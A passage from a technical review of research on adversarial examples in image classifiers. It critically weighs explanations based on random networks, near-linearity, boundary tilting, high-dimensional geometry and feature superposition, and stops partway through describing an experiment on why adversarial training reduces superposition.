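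De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in infinitely wide random networks, the nearest adversarial example to an input $x$ of dimension $d$ is usually at least about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ away, up to logarithmic factors. But moving the input by a fixed fraction of its length in a direction chosen in advance usually doesn't change the network's answer. Trained networks also tolerate much larger random perturbations than adversarial ones.

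These results cover fully connected or infinitely wide networks, while most image classifiers are convolutional networks of finite width. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that adversarial examples exist there too, but without a method for finding them. His bound on the distance is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d_c-2}}\,\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}\quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$$

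for units such as the hyperbolic tangent, with a similar bound for ReLU units. Here $d_c$ is the number of input channels, the values stored at each position, and $\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm, which is at most the input's length. A colour photograph has only three channels. For any $\tau$ large enough to make the probability positive, the bound is then longer than the photograph itself, so it says nothing useful about such images.

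*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that one gradient step from an input $x$ finds an adversarial example at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$ with probability at least 0.95, where $N$ is the number of input values and most of those values are not close to zero. The theorem assumes a fixed depth, smooth units (which excludes ReLU), and a number of channels that at most roughly doubles from layer to layer. Every layer, including the input, must have at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions in channels. With the constants in the proof, the one-step guarantee covers a 32-by-32 image only if every layer has more than 1,500 channels. The constants are probably far from the best possible, but the theorem does not yet apply to networks that classify colour photographs, which have only three input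 channels.

Random networks can be vulnerable without any learning, so vulnerability may be the default that training would have to remove. But random weights don't explain why attacks transfer. In 3,072 dimensions, two independent random linear functions have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a step that reverses one function's output typically changes the other's by only about 1/55 as much. Attacks that exploit vulnerability left over from random weights would therefore transfer poorly, like the bugs of Crawford and colleagues, whereas about half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD attacks gave a new network the same wrong label.

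There is little direct evidence on how much of this default vulnerability survives training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, after rescaling each image to a length of 28. For most images they found an adversarial example within a few units, compared with about 1 unit in the theory. De Palma and colleagues found that training on MNIST hardly changed the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while training on CIFAR-10 reduced it to roughly a third. Similar distances can have different causes, and training on CIFAR-10 evidently added some vulnerability. Montanari and Wu cite a proof of vulnerability for trained two-layer networks, but it covers at most about $\sqrt d$ training examples, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is about 55 examples, while the training set has 50,000. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained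 networks remain almost linear.

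## Explanations from linearity and high-dimensional geometry

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that trained networks, like random ones, are vulnerable because they are almost linear near ordinary inputs. Other researchers have studied the angle of the boundary between classes, or the odd properties of spaces with thousands of dimensions. All these explanations concern how far an ordinary input is from one the network gets wrong. Most leave open whether the network gains anything from the sensitivity that attackers exploit.

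### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier's score is the weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its $n$ input values. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score as follows:

$$w^\top(x+\eta)=w^\top x+w^\top\eta$$

An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the score most by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, so that $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of inputs $n$ even though $\varepsilon$ stays the same.

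For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of size 0.1 and the usual budget of 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by

$$3072\times 0.1\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 9.6$$

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only $\sqrt{3072}\times0.1\times\frac{8}{255}\approx0.17$. This explains why random noise is nearly harmless at a size where an adversarial perturbation succeeds.

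To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replace its loss near the input with a linear approximation:

$$L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\eta^\top\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$$

The gradient now plays the role of the weights, so the best perturbation within the budget is

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which would be the strongest possible attack if the network really were linear within the budget.

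Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks are close to linear. They also moved an image of a single digit further and further along the attack direction, and found that the network's scores changed almost linearly and that it gave the same wrong label over a wide range. That wide range doesn't fit an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might be rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs, like the rational numbers among the reals.

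Averaging over networks does not remove the problem either. An ensemble of twelve MNIST networks, trained from different random starts, misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. Averaging should have removed most of the quirks of individual networks, although the perturbation limit of 0.25 was large enough that few attacks would have depended on them.

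On the linear account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks all resemble the linear classifier for the same data. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A network built from units that respond only near a stored pattern agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

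Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest point at which the label changes, then for the nearest such point in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, so adversarial examples do fill broad regions, as this account holds. But adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries than ordinary ones, so a flat, linear-looking boundary cannot be what makes a network vulnerable. Vulnerability depends on how much a small change moves the score compared with the score the input already has.

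The linear account implies neither a malfunction nor a brittle solution. The imaginary watermark reader has useful weights, and it fails as the account describes, because the attacker's 1,000 tiny changes add up. A linear rule with useless weights would fail in the same way.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the ordinary score $w^\top x$ also grows with the number of inputs, so the attacker gains no relative advantage. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50. At both sizes, a linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

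This objection holds when the extra pixels repeat the same signal, as they do in an enlarged digit. When the terms of the ordinary score mostly cancel, as with random weights, the score grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so high dimension does help the attacker.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and to weight the pixels of the right half equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift the right half past grey toward the other class's colour, and a person would then agree with the new label. Linearity in 10,000 dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

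Their alternative starts from the fact that photographs fill only a thin sheet of the space of possible images. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes on this sheet, but it also extends beyond it. If the boundary crosses the sheet at a shallow angle, it stays close to the sheet over a long distance, so a small step off the sheet can reach the boundary.

Tilting the boundary like this can cost almost no accuracy. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with variance $v_\perp$ across the boundary and a much smaller variance $v_z$ in a second direction. If the boundary tilts towards the second direction from an angle $\theta_1$ to an angle $\theta_2$, the share of points that change label is

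$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

With $v_\perp=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points but reduces the typical distance from a point to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value. Further tilting can make that distance far smaller.

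Tanay and Griffin measure tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each image the label of the class whose average image is closer. They distinguish tilts that improve accuracy from tilts that exceed what the most accurate classifier needs. In the earlier example with two features, the nearest-centroid rule is right 84% of the time. The best linear rule is tilted about 83 degrees away from it, towards the low-variance feature B, and is right 99.6% of the time. The rule $A+10N$, which includes the useless quantity N, is tilted about 84 degrees away from A but is still right only 84% of the time. Although the two angles are almost the same, the tilt towards B is a brittle solution and the tilt towards N is a malfunction.

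Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) let the decision boundary tilt to fit peculiarities of the training images, and the right amount of regularisation prevented this. This is weak evidence about deep networks, because their adversarial perturbations often transfer to other networks, and a new network can learn the correct classes from them. A deep network's boundary may also tilt for other reasons, for example because the network stores several features along overlapping directions that interfere with one another.

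The tilting account fits the effect of adversarial training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues behaves similarly.

### Errors on two spheres

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points are close to any set that contains a reasonable share of them, a property called concentration of measure. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used this property to argue that a small error rate can put nearly every input close to an error.

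Their data are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and found no errors. They then ran PGD but returned the point to its sphere after every step, so that each altered point was still a valid example of its class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Since these errors are on the spheres, a boundary that tilts close to the data outside the sheet cannot explain them.

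The theorem behind this result holds for any classifier. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, with $p$ at least one half, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability $p$. To see why, imagine someone arranging the errors to be as far from the other points as possible. The best arrangement is a single cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere must therefore begin at a height of about $2.33\times0.045\approx0.10$, while nearly all points are within 0.09 of the equator. On a circle, by contrast, an arc containing 1%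 of the points would be about a quarter-turn away from the average point.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and compared their errors with this limit. The networks' few errors were about as far away as any arrangement allows, so making such a network more robust means making it much more accurate. Increasing the average distance to an error from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to below two in a million.

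The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, so it does not make adversarial examples inevitable. A classifier that uses only a point's distance from the origin, with a threshold of 1.15, makes no errors on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows how to build a nearly perfect and robust classifier for this problem from the distances between points.

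One of the three designs shows how training can miss the perfect solution. It squares its inputs, and its boundary is always an ellipsoid

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_iz_i^2=1$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such coefficients. With a million examples, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the wrong coefficients average out, and an attacker succeeds by concentrating the length on a few bad axes. Gilmer and colleagues also started a network from perfect coefficients and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within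 1,000 steps.

The theorem holds regardless of why the errors exist, so it implies neither malfunction nor a brittle solution. The squaring network is harder to classify. Its rule is brittle because it relies on a regularity of ordinary points, the even spread of their length, which an attacker can disrupt. But correcting the network's wrong coefficients would not reduce its accuracy, so they are defects by the removal test.

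### Errors under random noise

Adding random noise to an image can reveal errors near it even when the test set contains none there. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues linked such errors to adversarial examples in a 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, which Salvatore and colleagues cite.

The arithmetic is simple if the boundary near the image is flat, an assumption that Gilmer and colleagues note in earlier work on the subject. Suppose someone adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, and the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so the distance to the boundary is

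$$d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time on a CIFAR-10 image, the decision boundary is 0.23 away in the L2 norm, less than half the usual budget of 0.5. The noise has a norm of about 5.5. A network can therefore withstand 99% of random perturbations but fail against an adversarial one 24 times smaller.

The same formula suggests why training on noisy images helps so little. Doubling the distance to a flat boundary means reducing the error rate on noisy images from 1% to below two in a million. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with random changes of $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% after adversarial training.

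The distance to the nearest error depends heavily on how flat the boundary is. If errors began at the same distance in every direction, a 1% error rate would put them about 5.7 away. Real boundaries are somewhere between flat and spherical. The relationship between error rate and distance also holds for any kind of error, so it doesn't show whether the network errs because noise hid a useful feature or triggered a useless one.

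### Natural images do not fill the space

Theorems based on concentration assume that the data are spread widely. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, of adversarial examples, checked this assumption for a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. It applies to images with values between 0 and 1, and to any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images. An image from that class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of an adversarial example, with probability at least

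$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If the class filled the whole space evenly, $U$ would be 1, and more than 99% of its images would have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart.

Real classes are far denser. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and wrote the volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$ for $n$ input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the smaller size, $U$ is at least $e^{2458}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 28, more than the distance between two random images. These estimates are rough, because the calculation required tens of thousands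 of flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies for each class, but they are so far from what the theorem requires that the conclusion is safe. A small volume does not prove that a robust classifier exists, since the classes must also be far enough apart.

Because the theory was inconclusive, they tested how adding pixels to the same pictures affects the networks. They used three datasets: the seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to their generators. Each picture came in four sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400, a 39-fold range in the number of inputs. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, three datasets and four sizes. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

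For the most robust network at each size, the squared change per value fell about 15-fold for the seeds, 6-fold for the food and 23-fold for the AI-generated pictures from the smallest size to the largest. The total length of the perturbation still grew, for food from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the attacker was changing many more values. If Shafahi and colleagues' bound described these classifiers with a fixed density, the total length would stay the same and the squared change per value would fall 39-fold. If Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were typical, the change per value would not fall. The measurements are between these two predictions.

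Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the network architecture. The experiment can't isolate geometry, because a larger photograph also contains fine detail that a smaller copy lacks. Networks were generally more accurate on the larger pictures, and part of that accuracy may come from faint patterns that small perturbations can reverse. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where the researchers think the networks rely on weaker cues. This is consistent with a brittle solution, but the experiment did not test whether the perturbations carried information about the classes. One architecture also resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, and its undefended version still became easier to fool as the original size increased. Some of the trend may therefore come from the attacker having more pixels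 to change, and not from the network processing more inputs.

Forcing a particular wrong label required a larger change than causing any error at all. For the food pictures, the mean squared change was 3.6 times as large at the smallest size and 2.6 times as large at the largest. For the AI-generated pictures, this ratio didn't fall with size, but it stayed below four on average. An image close to being misclassified tends to be fairly close to every other class too.

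### The set of images a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues try to explain why every image is close to every class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many directions that it passes close to any image.

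To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient of the log-probability of class $c$, move the image along it, reset any value that has left the permitted range, and repeat until the probability exceeds 0.9. A million such runs give a million samples. They then calculate how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

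$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the main axes of the samples. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for the photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies vastly more images than a person would. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a simpler version in 2014, when an MNIST network assigned a probability above one half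 to some digit for 98.35% of pure noise images.

A simplified model connects dimension with distance. Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point, and show that the squared distance from another random point averages about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2$$

where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid is flat adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is the remaining distance within the directions it does cover. With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance in their simulation fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

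Distance in this model depends on the ellipsoid's size as much as on its dimension. Even a full-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 507 if its effective radius is 0.1. A squared distance of 50 is also large for an attack, since a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3. The model shows how dimension could matter, but it doesn't reproduce actual vulnerability.

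### Eighteen networks, and the question of cause

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have sets that are lower-dimensional and further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern and were slightly shorter. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional sets were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, while samples from high-dimensional sets looked like noise.

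These are correlations, and the sampling method produces part of them. If a network changes its answer after a tiny step, each run stops almost where it began, and the samples are still almost random noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 mainly shows that the runs were short, which means that the network is easy to fool. In a robust network, the gradient has to change the noise a great deal, so the samples become more alike and the ratio falls. Dimension and distance both depend on the length of the same runs, so the second prediction is not an independent test of the first.

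A result with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, supports the same conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" and images that matched a string of random letters. Both sets had participation ratios above 135,000, although no concept corresponds to the random letters.

Treating the ratio as the dimension of the set also raises a mathematical difficulty. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any image above the 0.9 threshold can be changed slightly in any direction and remain above it. The set therefore has full dimension if it contains any images, in both robust and ordinary networks. The networks differ in how the sampled images are spread. The same threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60–70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

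A network can become more robust without a large drop in its measured participation ratio. One of the 18 networks had 43.21% robust accuracy, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. To show that dimension is a cause, researchers would have to reduce it directly, without training on attacks, and find that robustness improves. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce dimension.

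Replacing non-robust features with robust ones can by itself reduce the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold. The reduction that Salvatore and colleagues observed in robust networks therefore doesn't show, as they also argue, that these networks do more than ignore certain features and that non-robust features cannot be the sole explanation. The watermark reader, for example, relies on a single non-robust feature, the average of 1,000 pixel values. A sampler that starts from noise only has to raise those values slightly for the reader to classify the image as a dog with high confidence, and the samples still vary in practically every direction. If the classifier needed a visible shape instead, the sampler would have to draw one, and the ratio would fall.

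A high participation ratio is compatible with both a brittle solution and a malfunction, so the result is not evidence for non-robust features either. The classifier with the corrupted weight would give almost the same high ratio for "ostrich", because adding a faint checkerboard to any noise image is enough to produce that label. Distinguishing the two explanations still requires the prediction test.

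## Superposition: efficient storage of features and its cost

Geometry alone does not explain why training leaves a network sensitive in so many directions. One proposed reason is that a layer may have to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Some of these representations must then overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed this link to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tested it on very small networks.

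### More features than dimensions

A layer's output is a list of numbers, one per unit, so it is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Research on the inner workings of networks often assumes that a property of the input, such as fur, corresponds to a direction in this space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the output lies along that direction. A feature in this sense is any property that a layer represents in this way, whether or not it predicts a label. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one, the layer's output is

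$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

A later layer reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the correct value, and the sum is interference from the other features. Interference disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with 20 units can have at most 20 perpendicular directions. If the layer stores more than 20 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

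Superposition can work because most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs, and an absent feature causes no interference. In the simplest case, two features with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the stored value is $h=a_1-a_2$. One ReLU unit reads the first feature as $\max(0,h)$, and another reads the second as $\max(0,-h)$. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, the units correctly output 0.8 and 0. If both are present, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, the units output 0.2 and 0, which are both far too low. But if each feature is independently present in 5% of inputs, both are present in only one input in 400.

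Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement an antipodal pair, and the ReLU is essential to it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the share of the features' variation that the ReLU units miss falls towards zero as the features become rarer, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half.

### Twenty small overlaps

In a larger layer, a feature can overlap slightly with many others. Suppose a target feature overlaps with twenty others, with $v_j^\top v_i=0.1$ for each. The twenty are independent, and each is present in 2% of inputs, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network adds a bias of $-0.15$ to the target's readout before applying the ReLU. When the target is absent, one other feature can raise the readout by at most 0.1, so the output is still zero. The combined interference from all twenty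 exceeds 0.15 in only about 1% of inputs.

An attacker can raise all twenty features by 0.2 at once. Each change adds only 0.02 to the readout, but together they overcome the bias:

$$20\times0.1\times0.2-0.15=0.25$$

The network now detects a feature that is absent. As in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, the tiny changes add up only because they are aligned. With random signs, they would typically total about 0.09, and the bias would suppress them. Superposition adds to that account by explaining why a readout would depend on unrelated features.

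How much the attacker gains depends on the perturbation budget. With a limit on each separate change, the attacker can move the target's readout by $1+20\times0.1=3$ times as much as if no features overlapped, counting the change to the target itself. With an L2 budget, the readout moves at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(v_j^\top v_i)^2}$$

times the length of the perturbation, where the sum includes $i=j$. In this example that is $\sqrt{1.2}\approx1.10$, so the overlaps hardly help. They help more in a crowded layer. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the sum is 5 and the readout can move about 2.2 times as far as without overlap, for a squared error five times as large.

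Elhage and colleagues measured the effect in networks that squeeze a list of features $x$ through a narrow layer and then rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ contains the biases. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. With it, they stored more as the features became sparser. When attacks had an L2 length of 10% of the average input's, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, as the arithmetic above suggests. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but removed it completely only when the attacks were 80% as long as the inputs. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

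### A hundred features in twenty units

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the much bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks of the same kind to store 100 features in 20 units, and varied how often each feature was present, from every input to one input in ten. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

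Gorton and Lewis mainly used a different attack, which adds a little noise to the input and then takes one step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on more than the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they conjecture that some patterns of overlap are safer than others.

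Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, because when fewer features are present, fewer ReLU units are active and an attack has fewer routes through the network. They also changed robustness while keeping sparsity fixed, by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict.

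The evidence from a real network is less direct because nobody knows its true features. Gorton and Lewis used existing versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild a layer's output from a few of them at a time. With the same number of directions allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

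Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore more of the image, so its outputs vary in fewer dimensions and are easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise say that untested confounds limit what we can infer about interference from the reconstruction error.

PGD attacks also raised the average number of active dictionary directions in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more directions to reconstruct any unusual output. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't measure how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability, because they had no way to vary superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed.

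### A measure that points the other way

Using a different measure, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They also train a sparse autoencoder, but then calculate each dictionary direction's share $p_i$ of the total activity and count the effective number of features as

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}$$

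Four directions with equal shares of the activity count as 4 features. If one direction has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2 features. The measure of superposition is this count divided by the number of neurons in the layer. In toy models whose true features are known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct answer.

With adversarial training, networks that had ample capacity for a simple task became more robust while using more effective features, but they used fewer when the task was harder or capacity was lower. This pattern appeared in several architectures, including ResNet-18, and on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

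These results count against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability, because under the definition Bereska and colleagues use, features have to interfere only when they outnumber the neurons. A network with spare neurons could add features without adding interference. Counting features also ignores how their directions are arranged, which seems to matter in Gorton and Lewis's toy models. Two measures based on sparse autoencoders disagree about the effect of adversarial training, so researchers can't yet rely on either to determine how much superposition a real network has.

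### Predicting attacks and their transfer

If attacks exploit interference, we should be able to predict them from the feature directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first released in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then computes a score for each class, without any ReLU in the main version. The correct label can be recalculated after an attack, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

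For a network of this kind, the L2 perturbation that most favours target class $t$ over source class $s$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

where $W_e$ is the compressing matrix, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions that the network uses to score the two classes. In the trained networks, evidence for each class points roughly along that class's scoring direction. The attack therefore also changes the evidence for any third class whose direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$. Successful PGD attacks matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. This shows that PGD finds nearly the best attack, but the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out.

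Stevinson and colleagues found evidence that superposition affects robustness by varying how much of it a network used. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. They also forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

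Correlations in the data affected how often attacks transferred between networks. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less, so strong correlations leave fewer possible arrangements. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their feature directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes' evidence occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Attacks may therefore transfer because networks share a pattern of interference, as well as because they share features.

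Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how each attack would change the scores of all the classes other than the source and target, and compared these predictions with the actual changes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the correlation with two dimensions is hard to avoid, because two numbers determine all ten scores, so raising one score strongly limits how the others can change.

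Interference between classes therefore explains little about attacks on the network with ten dimensions, although that network is also vulnerable. Shi and colleagues note that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly constant in these experiments, while the correlation changed a great deal. Overlapping features in earlier layers might still be responsible, but the main experiments measured only the final layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they do not claim that it is necessary. They expect an attacker to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

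### Which features adversarial training drops

Neither toy experiment explains why adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training makes networks abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi first reproduced the reduction that Gorton and Lewis had found, again with 100 features and 20 units. To know which features were robust, he then built data in which he multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, calling the first group robust and the second non-robust.

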